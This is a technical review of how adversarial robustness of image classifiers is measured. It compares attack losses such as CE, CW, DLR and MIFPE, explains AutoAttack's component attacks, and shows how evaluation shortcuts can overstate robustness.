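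DLR and CW differ in practice because the denominator of DLR changes as the image changes. If it were constant, CW would serve as well as DLR. Suppose a step moves the logits from 10, 8, 4, 2 to 5, 4, 2, 1, with the correct class listed first. The CW loss rises from −2 to −1, which looks like progress, but the network has only become less confident overall. DLR stays at −1/3 because the gap between the top two logits has shrunk in proportion to the gap between the first and third. On a network whose logits can shrink this way, a CW attack may use up its steps lowering their scale and never reach the decision boundary.

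The denominator also changes the direction of the search. Let r be the ratio (z_y − z_π2) / (z_y − z_π3), which is the DLR loss without its minus sign. Differentiating the loss for a correctly classified point gives

∇DLR = [ ∇z_π2 − (1 − r) · ∇z_y − r · ∇z_π3 ] / (z_y − z_π3)

Like the CW step, the DLR step raises the runner-up with full weight. But it splits the downward weight between the correct class and the third-ranked class, while CW puts it all on the correct class. In the example r is 1/3, so a third of the downward weight falls on the third class. If the second and third classes are nearly tied, r is close to 1 and the step barely lowers the correct class. As the image approaches the decision boundary, r goes to zero and the DLR direction converges to the CW direction.

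Croce and Hein say the denominator biases the attack towards changing the decision, since it favours points where the top two classes have equal logits and the third is lower. But lowering the third logit does not by itself cause a misclassification, so one would expect DLR to be slightly less efficient than CW on a network with informative gradients.

### How the losses compare

The measurements fit this expectation. Croce and Hein compared the losses using their tests of APGD and PGD on 43 networks. With the best attack for each loss, CW was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on any one network and never more than 5 points better. They conclude that DLR is more stable and that its failures are less severe.

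The table gives the lowest robust accuracy that APGD or any of the six PGD versions reached on each of six of the CIFAR-10 networks. Engstrom et al., Alayrac et al. and Rice et al. trained the first three with variants of adversarial training. The others are by Zhang and Xu (2020), Wang and Zhang (2019, the second of two networks) and Atzmon et al. DLR here means the untargeted loss.

| Network | CE | CW | DLR | AutoAttack |
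|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 51.52% | 51.94% | 52.65% | 49.25% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 59.86% | 61.13% | 62.03% | 56.03% |
| Rice and colleagues | 56.76% | 55.07% | 55.72% | 53.42% |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52% | 57.87% | 46.72% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.03% | 56.71% | 35.15% | 26.93% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | about 40% | 44.45% | 40.22% |

On the first three networks, DLR is never the strongest loss and is the weakest on two. This is typical. On each of the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, APGD left fewer images correctly classified with CW than with untargeted DLR, though the differences are small, from 0.01 to about one percentage point. Under ℓ2, the choice of loss hardly matters, and untargeted DLR was not the strongest on any of the six networks.

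DLR's advantage over CW comes almost entirely from five of the 43 defences, including the two in the middle rows of the table. With APGD as the search method, CW left robust accuracy about 3 to 27 points higher than DLR did on these five. DLR has the lower mean robust accuracy across all 43, but without the five, CW would have the lower mean by roughly 0.6 points. These are also the defences on which plain PGD with a step of 2ε did clearly better than APGD.

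It is less clear why DLR does so much better on them. The cause must lie in how its denominator varies from point to point, because multiplying the logits by a constant leaves a CW attack unchanged. The CW attack may be lowering the overall scale of the logits without getting closer to the decision boundary, which would fit the results, but Croce and Hein did not test this.

The last row fits poorly with the usual account of DLR. The network of Atzmon and colleagues is the standard example of why scale invariance matters, yet its robust accuracy is more than four points lower under CW than under untargeted DLR. It is even marginally lower under CW than under the whole AutoAttack ensemble. The experiment is a strong argument against using CE alone, but it gives no reason to prefer DLR to CW.

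Yu and Xu also compared the CW and DLR losses, using PGD with momentum, 100 iterations and a step size that shrinks on a fixed schedule. CW was stronger than untargeted DLR on 39 of 40 combinations of network and threat model. They tested none of the five defences on which CW failed badly, so their result does not contradict Croce and Hein's. The ranking of the two losses depends on how many unusual defences an evaluation includes.

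For a standard test, avoiding rare large errors matters more than a half-point difference on ordinary networks, because users don't know in advance which defences are well behaved. This argument is strongest against CE. A network by Pang and colleagues (2020) had 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under the targeted DLR attack, APGD-DLR-T. Across the 49 deterministic networks in Croce and Hein's main comparison, APGD-DLR-T was never more than 12 points behind the best attack in the ensemble.

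### Where the DLR loss does not help

The DLR loss needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted form needs at least four. Replacing that logit with the second-largest would not work for two classes, because the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified input. Evaluators of binary classifiers therefore have to use another loss, such as CW.

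DLR is also at a disadvantage against randomised defences, whose decision on the same input can change between runs. An image pushed just over the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Croce and Hein keep CE for such defences because maximising it continues to reduce the probability of the correct class even after the decision has changed. APGD-CE was stronger than APGD-DLR in all nine of their tests on these defences. On one network, accuracy was 7.19% under APGD-CE and 12.63% under APGD-DLR.

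A better loss cannot supply information that the network's gradients lack. If a defence makes the logits jump between values, their gradients do not show the attacker where the jumps are. The gradient of the DLR loss does not either, because the loss is a ratio of logit differences.

### Other remedies for logit scale

Xu and colleagues remove the scale earlier in the network. The last layer computes each class's logit by taking the dot product of the feature vector from the previous layers and the class's weight vector, then adding a constant. The dot product depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them. Their attack, Scale-Invariant PGD (SI-PGD), keeps only the cosine of the angle, multiplies it by 15 and puts the result into the CE loss in place of the logit. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between two classes cannot exceed 30, and the weights in the gradient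 do not underflow in single precision.

Multiplying a network's logits by factors between 0.001 and 1,000 changed the result of ordinary PGD considerably but did not change that of SI-PGD. On seven defences at ε = 8/255, with 20 steps and one run, SI-PGD left accuracy between 0.18 and 1.18 points lower than PGD on the CW loss did, and CW was stronger than DLR on all seven. But the SI-PGD paper writes the CW and DLR formulas with probabilities instead of logits. If the experiments also used probabilities, neither attack was the standard one, and DLR was no longer scale-invariant.

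SI-PGD ignores the lengths of the class weight vectors, which affect the network's decision, so the class with the largest cosine may not be the one the network predicts. It also does poorly on networks trained with the same cosines. When Xu and colleagues added their cosine term to TRADES, accuracy was 54.77% under SI-PGD, 53.56% under CW and 50.60% under AutoAttack. The new training method's gain over ordinary TRADES was 2.5 points when measured with SI-PGD but only 0.5 with AutoAttack.

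Very small logits also cause problems. Xu and colleagues tested a version of TRADES with hypersphere embedding, which replaces the logits with cosines during training. Under PGD with the CE loss, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.45%, over six points above ordinary TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it was 49.86%, slightly below ordinary TRADES. They suspect the apparent improvement comes from PGD's sensitivity to the scale of the logits.

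Underflow can't explain this, because small logits give small gaps. Yu and Xu blame rounding errors. They held the gap between the two largest logits at a chosen value throughout the attack, by rescaling the logits at each iteration, and found that PGD worked best when the gap was about 1. Their proposed loss, called MIFPE for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", is therefore the CE loss with all logits divided by the current gap:

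MIFPE(z, y) = CE( z / (z_π1 − z_π2), y )

The attack treats the divisor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Logits of 10, 8, 4 and 2 become 5, 4, 2 and 1, and logits 100 times as large become the same four values. MIFPE is therefore as insensitive to scale as DLR, but every class still contributes to the gradient.

It works well. Yu and Xu found it stronger than CE, CW and DLR in all 40 of their comparisons. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues it left 40.06%, compared with 79.12% for CE, 45.10% for DLR and 40.07% for CW. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, its 100 iterations always came within 0.6 points of the lowest published figure, which comes from ensembles that use at least 4,900. They also replaced the DLR loss inside APGD with MIFPE, which lowered robust accuracy from 45.90% to 40.49%. (The caption of that table names TRADES, but the figures match the network of Atzmon and colleagues.)

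The rounding explanation is less well supported than the results. If rounding errors were weakening the CE attack, it should be noticeably stronger in double precision than in half precision, where rounding errors are far larger. Yu and Xu ran ordinary PGD on a TRADES network in half, single and double precision, and robust accuracy was nearly the same each time. They conclude that higher precision is not a solution, but it seems at least as likely that rounding was not the main problem on that network.

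The formula for the CE gradient suggests another cause. With logits of 10, 8, 4 and 2, the runner-up class gets 98% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes. If the logits are divided by 100, its share falls to 34%, close to an equal split among the three. The attack then pushes towards all the wrong classes, although it only needs to reach one. Rescaling the logits puts most of the weight back on the runner-up, and would do so even in exact arithmetic.

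Yu and Xu also argue that CW and DLR lose strength because they ignore most of the logits. To test this, they scaled the logits so that all classes below a certain rank underflowed, and found that the attack grew stronger as more classes contributed. But the scaling also changes how the weight is shared among the contributing classes, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

A follow-up, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a value recomputed for each image at every iteration to minimise a bound on the gradient's relative error. The derivation assumes a fixed rounding error, but floating-point rounding error is roughly proportional to the size of the number. In the paper's comparison, the new loss, T-MIFPE, improves on MIFPE by less than 0.2 points even at best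 and is slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. All the experiments used one random seed, so gaps of a few hundredths of a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

The same comparison includes a CIFAR-10 network from MMA training, a method that tries to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Its accuracy was 47.69% under attack with the CE loss, 47.05% with T-MIFPE, and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Most of the CE loss's overestimate of robustness here must therefore have a cause other than the scale of the logits.

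## From attack runs to one worst-case figure for a model

A single APGD run returns one altered version of each test image, which the classifier gets right or wrong. To calculate the model's robust accuracy, evaluators usually make several runs, with different starting points, target classes or attacks, and combine the results image by image.

### Taking the worst case for each input

The evaluator starts by classifying the unaltered test inputs. Those the model gets wrong already count as errors, so there is no need to attack them. The evaluator then attacks the rest and counts an input as robust only if every run fails. For n test inputs with correct labels y_i, this gives

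robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_i min_r 1[ f(x_i⁽ʳ⁾) = y_i ]

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts, x_i⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, and x_i⁽ʳ⁾ is the version that run r produced. The bracket is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single successful run makes the minimum 0.

The total n includes the inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 8,714 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly and still labels 4,404 of them correctly after AutoAttack, which gives a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Dividing by 8,714 instead would give 50.5%, which is not comparable with other published results.

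The minimum also has to be inside the sum, taken separately for each image. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 4 to 7. Alone, A leaves 50% robust accuracy and B leaves 60%. But only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the worst-case figure is 30%. Reporting the better attack's result would overstate robustness by 20 points, and averaging the two would overstate it by 25. A real attacker can use a different method on each image, so the evaluator has to allow for that.

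An image counts as broken once any attack succeeds on it, so the attacks can run one after another, each on only the images that survived the previous ones. This saves a lot of computation. But the number of images a later attack breaks then measures only what it adds to the earlier attacks, and an attack that breaks none of the remaining images may still be strong on its own.

### Restarts and target classes

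Repeating an attack helps only if the new run searches somewhere else. A restart changes the starting point, and a targeted run changes the wrong class that the attack pushes towards. Croce and Hein compared the two approaches with the DLR loss by running untargeted APGD-DLR with five random restarts, and APGD-DLR-T once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have ten classes each, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset.

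Targeting gave lower robust accuracy than restarts on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The median reduction was about 2.5 percentage points, and the largest was 12.48 points, on a 2020 defence by Kim and Wang, where accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The six largest reductions included all five defences on which the CW loss had done much worse than DLR, so the choice between restarts and targets matters most on networks that are already difficult to attack.

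The comparison is not quite fair, because nine runs of 100 iterations take almost twice as much computation as five. But the extra runs alone are unlikely to explain the gain, since going from one run to five with the CE loss lowered robust accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.31 points on the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255. A more likely explanation is that untargeted restarts mostly push an image towards the same wrong class. This fits Yamamura and colleagues' finding that an APGD run with the CW loss almost never switches class.

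On MNIST, by contrast, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks, by up to 1.41 points, stronger on two and equal on one. Restarts seem to matter more on this dataset, where the median gain in the same comparison of one CE run with five was about 1.1 points. Croce and Hein still chose targeted attacks for AutoAttack because Square Attack, another member of the ensemble, does better on MNIST than either version of APGD-DLR.

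"APGD-DLR" can mean either the untargeted or the targeted attack, so readers need to check which one a paper used. Croce and Hein use the name for the targeted attack in parts of their paper. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the documentation of their code, lists "APGD-DLR" as a member of the ensemble and specifies only further down that the standard version is targeted. It also records that they switched from untargeted to targeted attacks in August 2020, so earlier AutoAttack figures come from a different ensemble. Other papers avoid the ambiguity by using a separate name. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) uses "APGD-T", and *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) uses "APGD-t". On Kim and Wang's network, the results of the two versions differ by more than 12 points.

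### What AutoAttack runs

The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

| Attack | What it uses | Runs per input | Budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient of the CE loss | 1, untargeted | 100 iterations |
| APGD-DLR-T | Gradient of the targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients of the logits | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
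| Square Attack | Output scores only | 1, untargeted | 5,000 queries |

A query is one input submitted to the network. All other settings are the same for every model. AutoAttack+, a version that needs more computation, runs APGD-CE with five restarts and adds untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB with five restarts each. A separate version tests randomised models.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the evaluator then checks whether that change is within the budget ε. APGD instead searches within ε for any misclassified point.

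To find the decision boundary, FAB treats the network as linear near the current point. As Brooks and colleagues explain, the distance to the boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class t is then approximately

distance ≈ (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖

The numerator is the correct logit's lead, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink. For an ℓ∞ threat model, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. If the lead is 2 and the sum is 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). On a linear network, one step of this length would land exactly on the boundary. Real networks are not linear, so FAB repeats the estimate from each new point. It also moves its points back towards the original image to shrink the perturbation, and keeps the closest misclassified point it has found.

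This formula suggests that FAB can succeed where APGD-CE fails because its estimated distance, like the DLR loss, does not change when all the logits are rescaled. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, whose very large logits make the CE loss ineffective, FAB left 40.73% robust accuracy, about half of what APGD-CE left. But FAB needs informative gradients, and it failed on every image against one defence with a discontinuous network.

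The untargeted form of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration, so its computation grows with the number of classes. Croce and Hein found this impractical for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted form considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target. It was also stronger than the untargeted form on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 networks where they compared the two.

Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients. It changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, submits the result to the network, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule designed for 10,000 queries. AutoAttack stops after 5,000 without rescaling the schedule, so the attack never reaches the later stages with the smallest squares. It is still the attack in AutoAttack most likely to expose a model with useless gradients, because it doesn't depend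 on them.

### What the other attacks add to APGD-DLR-T

Croce and Hein report each attack's result on the full test set as well as the combined figure. These are six of their ℓ∞ results:

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR-T | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
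| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Wang and Zhang (first network), CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Mądry et al., MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Jang et al., MNIST | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

On the network of Carmon and colleagues, the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks at this budget, the other three attacks together broke just one image, out of 10,000 tested, that APGD-DLR-T had missed. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, they broke 24. Small gaps like these were typical. APGD-DLR-T came within 0.1 points of the whole ensemble on 26 of the 40 deterministic networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap was larger than one point on only five.

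Wang and Zhang's network is one of the five, with a gap of 4.26 points. FAB is the strongest single attack on it, but the ensemble's figure is almost two points lower than FAB's. The other attacks must therefore break some images that FAB does not, as in the ten-image example. An evaluator who reported only the lowest of the four separate results would have overstated the network's robustness.

The MNIST gaps have another cause, which is that Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine networks and tied on the ninth, where robust accuracy is zero. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone came within 0.06 points of the ensemble, so the other three attacks add almost nothing to it. APGD-DLR-T overestimated robust accuracy by about two points on that network and by 5.57 points on the one by Jang and colleagues. Both networks are adversarially trained,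 so an evaluator cannot assume that only unconventional defences require Square Attack.

### The largest failure of each attack

An evaluator who can afford only one attack should care about its worst result as well as its average. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the strongest single attack on the same network, and looked for the largest shortfall. Their main results give the following:

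| Attack | Largest shortfall | Robust accuracy it left | Strongest single attack on that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-DLR-T | 11.90 points | 32.34% | Square Attack, 20.44% |
| FAB | 58.84 points | 79.28% | Square Attack, 20.44% |
| Square Attack | 70.90 points | 71.43% | APGD-DLR-T, 0.53% |
| APGD-CE | 89.48 points | 89.48% | APGD-DLR-T and FAB, 0.00% |

Croce and Hein report a 70-point shortfall for Square Attack. Their appendix includes a larger one, on a network whose robust accuracy was 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD-DLR-T. This suggests that Square Attack can fail about as badly as APGD-CE.

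These results are the main argument for using APGD-DLR-T alone. It gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks, or tied for it, on 34 of the 40 CIFAR and ImageNet networks. For 45 of the 49 networks overall, it gave a lower figure than the defence's own paper reported. The full ensemble did so for 48, and APGD-CE for only 21.

APGD-DLR-T uses nine times as many iterations as APGD-CE, so the comparison is uneven, but this explains little of APGD-CE's worst failure. Running APGD-CE five times instead of once on the same network lowered its result only from 89.48% to 85.58%, when the correct figure was zero.

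The figure of under 12 points is the gap between APGD-DLR-T and the best single attack. The gap to the combined result on the same network is larger, at 13.84 points. The figure is also only the largest gap in this collection of defences, and APGD-DLR-T could well fail by more on a new one. Based on the same results, Square Attack is the best single choice for MNIST.

### What an evaluation costs

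Each APGD iteration takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For an image that stays correctly classified throughout, APGD-CE therefore takes about 200 passes and APGD-DLR-T about 1,800. Square Attack takes 5,000 forward passes.

Melis and colleagues measured how much each attack contributes for its cost. They ran AutoAttack on four networks with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the results after each stage. For a convolutional network trained with extra images from a generative model, at ε = 8/255, these were the running totals:

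| Attacks run so far | Images counted as broken | Average passes per image | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 286 | 196 | 74 |
| + APGD-DLR-T | 322 | 1,440 | 556 |
| + FAB | 322 | 3,290 | 1,258 |
| + Square Attack | 322 | 6,683 | 2,449 |

APGD-CE took 3% of the total time and accounted for most of the broken images, which is a good reason to run it first. FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the time and broke no additional images. Results were similar on two other adversarially trained networks, with FAB adding at most one image and Square Attack none. On the fourth network, whose defence makes gradients unreliable, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%.

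More robust models take more computation to evaluate, because more images go through all four attacks. When Melis and colleagues tested the ℓ2 counterpart of the first network, only 172 images counted as broken and the average rose to 8,112 passes. On the fourth network, the average was 1,818 passes.

They recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR-T on ordinary robust models and keeping the full ensemble for when the evaluator suspects useless gradients. On CIFAR-10 this is a reasonable way to save about three quarters of the time. But 1,000 images are too few to detect a gain of a few hundredths of a point, and the recommendation does not carry over to MNIST, where Croce and Hein's results depend heavily on Square Attack. The evaluator must also suspect useless gradients beforehand, and Square Attack is one of the best ways to discover them. A sensible compromise is to use the two APGD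 attacks while developing a defence and the full ensemble for the published figure.

### Shortcuts and the direction of their errors

Leaving out attacks, target classes or restarts can raise the measured robust accuracy but never lower it, provided the remaining runs stay the same. The increase may be negligible, as it was when FAB was left out in most of the tests by Melis and colleagues, or it may be several percentage points.

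Using fewer iterations also tends to raise the figure, but the effect on a single image is less predictable. APGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so a 40-iteration run may occasionally fool the model on an image where a 100-iteration run fails.

Software defaults can introduce this error without the evaluator noticing. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, includes a version of APGD that by default runs once for 10 steps with the CE loss. A paper that reports "robust accuracy under APGD" with these settings has used a tenth as many iterations as the weakest APGD attack in AutoAttack, and the loss with the worst known failures.

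Testing fewer images can make the measured robust accuracy too high or too low. If the evaluator picks 2,500 of 10,000 test images at random and the robust accuracy is around 70%, the standard error relative to the full test set is about 0.8 points. The measured figure is no longer a strict upper bound on robust accuracy for the full test set, because the sample may contain a larger share of vulnerable images than the full set.

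Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, combined several of these shortcuts to save computation. Wang proposes a new final layer for existing robust networks, which classifies an image by its distance to a typical representation of each class. To test it, Wang dropped FAB, reduced the attacks from 100 steps to 40, and used a fixed 25% of the CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Wang calls one of the attacks "APGD-DLR" but does not say whether it was targeted.

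Wang argues that the comparison between the original and modified networks is still valid because both were attacked with the same settings. That is true only if the weaker attack misses about as many adversarial examples on both. Wang acknowledges that the new layer makes gradients unreliable, and therefore attacks it partly through substitute models with smoother gradients. An attack with fewer steps could easily miss more adversarial examples on the modified network, which would exaggerate the improvement.

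The reported gains range from 0.4 to 5.6 points on the two CIFAR datasets. The smallest, on CIFAR-100, is 10 images out of 2,500, so a slightly stronger attack could erase it. Wang also defines the final result as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. If the evaluation followed that definition literally, it used the lowest accuracy under any single attack instead of the worst case for each image, which again makes a model look more robust than it is.

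## Whether newer single attacks are stronger

Several papers since 2020 have proposed a single attack to replace APGD-DLR, and each reports lower robust accuracy. Most compare their attack with the untargeted version, which uses 100 iterations per image. The targeted version, APGD-DLR-T, is harder to beat and uses up to 900. On adversarially trained networks, the best newer attacks come close to the full AutoAttack ensemble with far less computation. It is less clear whether they protect against very large errors on unusual defences as well as the DLR loss does.

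### A margin between probabilities

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the CE loss can mislead an attack, using two altered versions of one image and a ten-class network. In the first version, the network gave the correct class a probability of 30.25% and the best wrong class 20.24%, so the attack failed, and the CE loss was 1.196. In the second, the correct class had 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack succeeded, but the CE loss was only 1.057. An attack that kept the version with the higher loss would have discarded the adversarial example.

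The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) of Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, avoids this by maximising the difference between the two probabilities:

PM(x, y) = p_max − p_y

Here p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. The loss is −0.10 for the first version and 0.23 for the second. Like the CW loss, it is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

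The PM loss is closely related to both CE and CW. The CE loss is −log p_y. Adding log p_max to it gives the CW loss, because log p_max − log p_y equals the difference between the two logits. The gradient of the PM loss contains the same two terms, each weighted by a probability:

∇PM = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

Let m = p_y − p_max be the margin that the attack still has to close. The gradient raises the runner-up's logit with weight p_max · (1 + m) and the logit of every other wrong class i with weight p_i · m. When the network is confident, m is close to 1, and the attack moves almost as it would with the CE loss, except that the runner-up has twice the weight. At the decision boundary, m is zero, so the other classes have no weight and the direction is the same as for CW. The attack can therefore raise the logits of many wrong classes early on and focus on one at the end.

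Unlike DLR, the PM loss depends on the scale of the logits. On a network with very large logits, the PM gradient underflows to zero just as the CE gradient does, so PMA should fail in the same way as APGD-CE.

### PMA at equal budgets

PMA also replaces APGD's search rule. It runs for 100 iterations from a random starting point. The first 25 iterations only lower p_y, and the other 75 maximise the PM loss. In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero along a cosine curve, whether or not the loss is rising.

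Xie and colleagues tested 29 models from the top of RobustBench, with ε = 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Every attack in this table except AutoAttack is untargeted and ran once for 100 iterations. The figures are averages over the models for each dataset.

| Dataset | APGD, CE | APGD, DLR | APGD, CW | APGD, PM | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 models) | 70.4% | 68.5% | 68.4% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 67.4% |
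| CIFAR-100 (8 models) | 41.1% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet (11 models) | 56.4% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 53.5% |

The PM loss was stronger than CE, DLR and CW on every model when all four used the same APGD search rule. Its advantage over DLR was about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-10, however, changing the search rule contributes more than changing the loss. Replacing APGD's rule with PMA's two stages lowers accuracy by a further 0.7 points. This two-stage procedure comes from an earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, which uses the CW loss and its parts. Within the same procedure, switching from the logit margin to the probability margin lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 points on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3 on ImageNet. Much of PMA's lead over APGD-DLR therefore comes from its stages and step sizes.

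PMA lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models, tied with it on a third, and was at most 0.37 points behind on the other 26 models. Since AutoAttack includes APGD-DLR-T, PMA can be at most 0.37 points behind that attack on these models too. Xie and colleagues' comparison of individual attacks leaves out APGD-DLR-T, so it doesn't show which of the two is stronger on average. But PMA uses at most a ninth as many iterations as APGD-DLR-T, and on one ImageNet model it took 718 seconds for 10,000 images, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack.

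Running PMA and then a targeted APGD attack is better still. This combination gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took about a quarter of the time.

### What the million-image test measured

Because PMA is fast, Xie and colleagues could test models on far more images than usual. They built a dataset called CC1M from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They removed unavailable pictures and meaningless icons, then kept the million images that a statistical measure rated least unusual.

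These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, right or wrong. For the five best ImageNet models on RobustBench, relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test set but below 19% on CC1M, and their ranking changed. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

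Their own supplementary results suggest that something other than the size of the test set is responsible. They estimated that AutoAttack would need several months for all of CC1M, so they ran it on a random subset of 10,000 images. On that subset, PMA left the five models with robust accuracy between 16.5% and 18.0%, and AutoAttack left them with between 16.3% and 17.6%. Xie and colleagues repeat these figures in the supplement to the 2025 conference version. If the size of the test set were responsible, accuracy on the subset should have been much higher.

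The source of the images is a more likely cause. A model trained on ImageNet has to assign one of its 1,000 classes to every web picture, even when none of them fits, and a small change to the picture may alter such a prediction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two datasets. The results on CC1M show that these models' predictions are much less stable on other kinds of images, but they don't show that standard test sets are too small.

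On the million images, PMA reduced relative robustness by 3.56 to 11.86 points more than PGD with the CE loss did, with both attacks run for 100 iterations.

### Choosing which wrong class to attack

APGD-DLR-T gets much of its strength from attacking several wrong classes in turn, an idea older than AutoAttack. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y, the plain margin between that class and the correct one.

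*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests essentially this method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using 20 steps of size 2/255 per run. PGD left 49.36% accuracy with the CE loss and 48.48% with CW, but 46.43% when it targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately. The targeted attack had a larger budget, up to 180 steps per image. Still, AutoAttack left 46.12% on this network, so even fixed-step PGD comes close to AutoAttack when it targets every wrong class.

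The Minimum-Margin (MM) attack uses the plain margin as its loss and APGD's rule for halving the step size. It ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original image, targets the most probable one first, and stops as soon as an attack succeeds. The fast version, MM3, tries at most three classes with 20 steps each, and the strongest version, MM+, tries up to nine with 100 steps each.

The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack and the attack's running time. APGD-DLR is the untargeted version. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and WRN-34 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

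| Network and dataset | APGD-DLR | MM3 | MM+ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.85%, 305 s | 46.69%, 126 s | 46.11%, 1,421 s | 46.12%, 5,970 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.85%, 222 s | 22.98%, 91 s | 22.53%, 746 s | 22.53%, 2,967 s |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 50.64%, 871 s | 49.15%, 332 s | 47.29%, 4,431 s | 47.36%, 25,116 s |
| WRN-34, CIFAR-10 | 52.24%, 1,901 s | 50.26%, 796 s | 49.82%, 10,773 s | 49.82%, 40,178 s |

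(Gao and colleagues call this ensemble "T-AA" and use "AA" for a weaker one with untargeted attacks. Their headline claim that MM3 needs 3% of AutoAttack's time refers to the weaker ensemble.)

When compute is limited, MM3 is a better choice than untargeted APGD-DLR because it is stronger on all four networks and takes less than half the time. It is within about 0.6 points of AutoAttack on three of them, but 1.8 points behind on the SVHN network.

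MM+ matches AutoAttack in about a quarter of the time or less. Most of the saving probably comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which took up most of the time in Melis and colleagues' measurements. APGD-DLR-T has the same number of targets and iterations as MM+ and would save a similar amount of time. Gao and colleagues do not report APGD-DLR-T's result separately, so their main tables don't show whether the plain margin is better than the targeted DLR loss.

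### Whether the plain margin is enough

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Gao and colleagues compared the losses directly by attacking the CIFAR-10 test set with 20-step PGD and seven versions of the targeted margin. The plain version left 5,219 of the 10,000 images misclassified, and the targeted DLR loss left 5,078. The plain margin succeeded on 143 images where DLR failed, while DLR succeeded on only two where the plain margin failed. They conclude that dividing by another difference of logits weakens the attack.

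This fits the earlier evidence that DLR is slightly less efficient than CW on networks with informative gradients. But DLR is mainly useful on other networks. Gao and colleagues also tested 12 RobustBench defences under ℓ∞, and these too are mostly adversarially trained, so the results cannot show what happens on the kinds of defences where CW fails.

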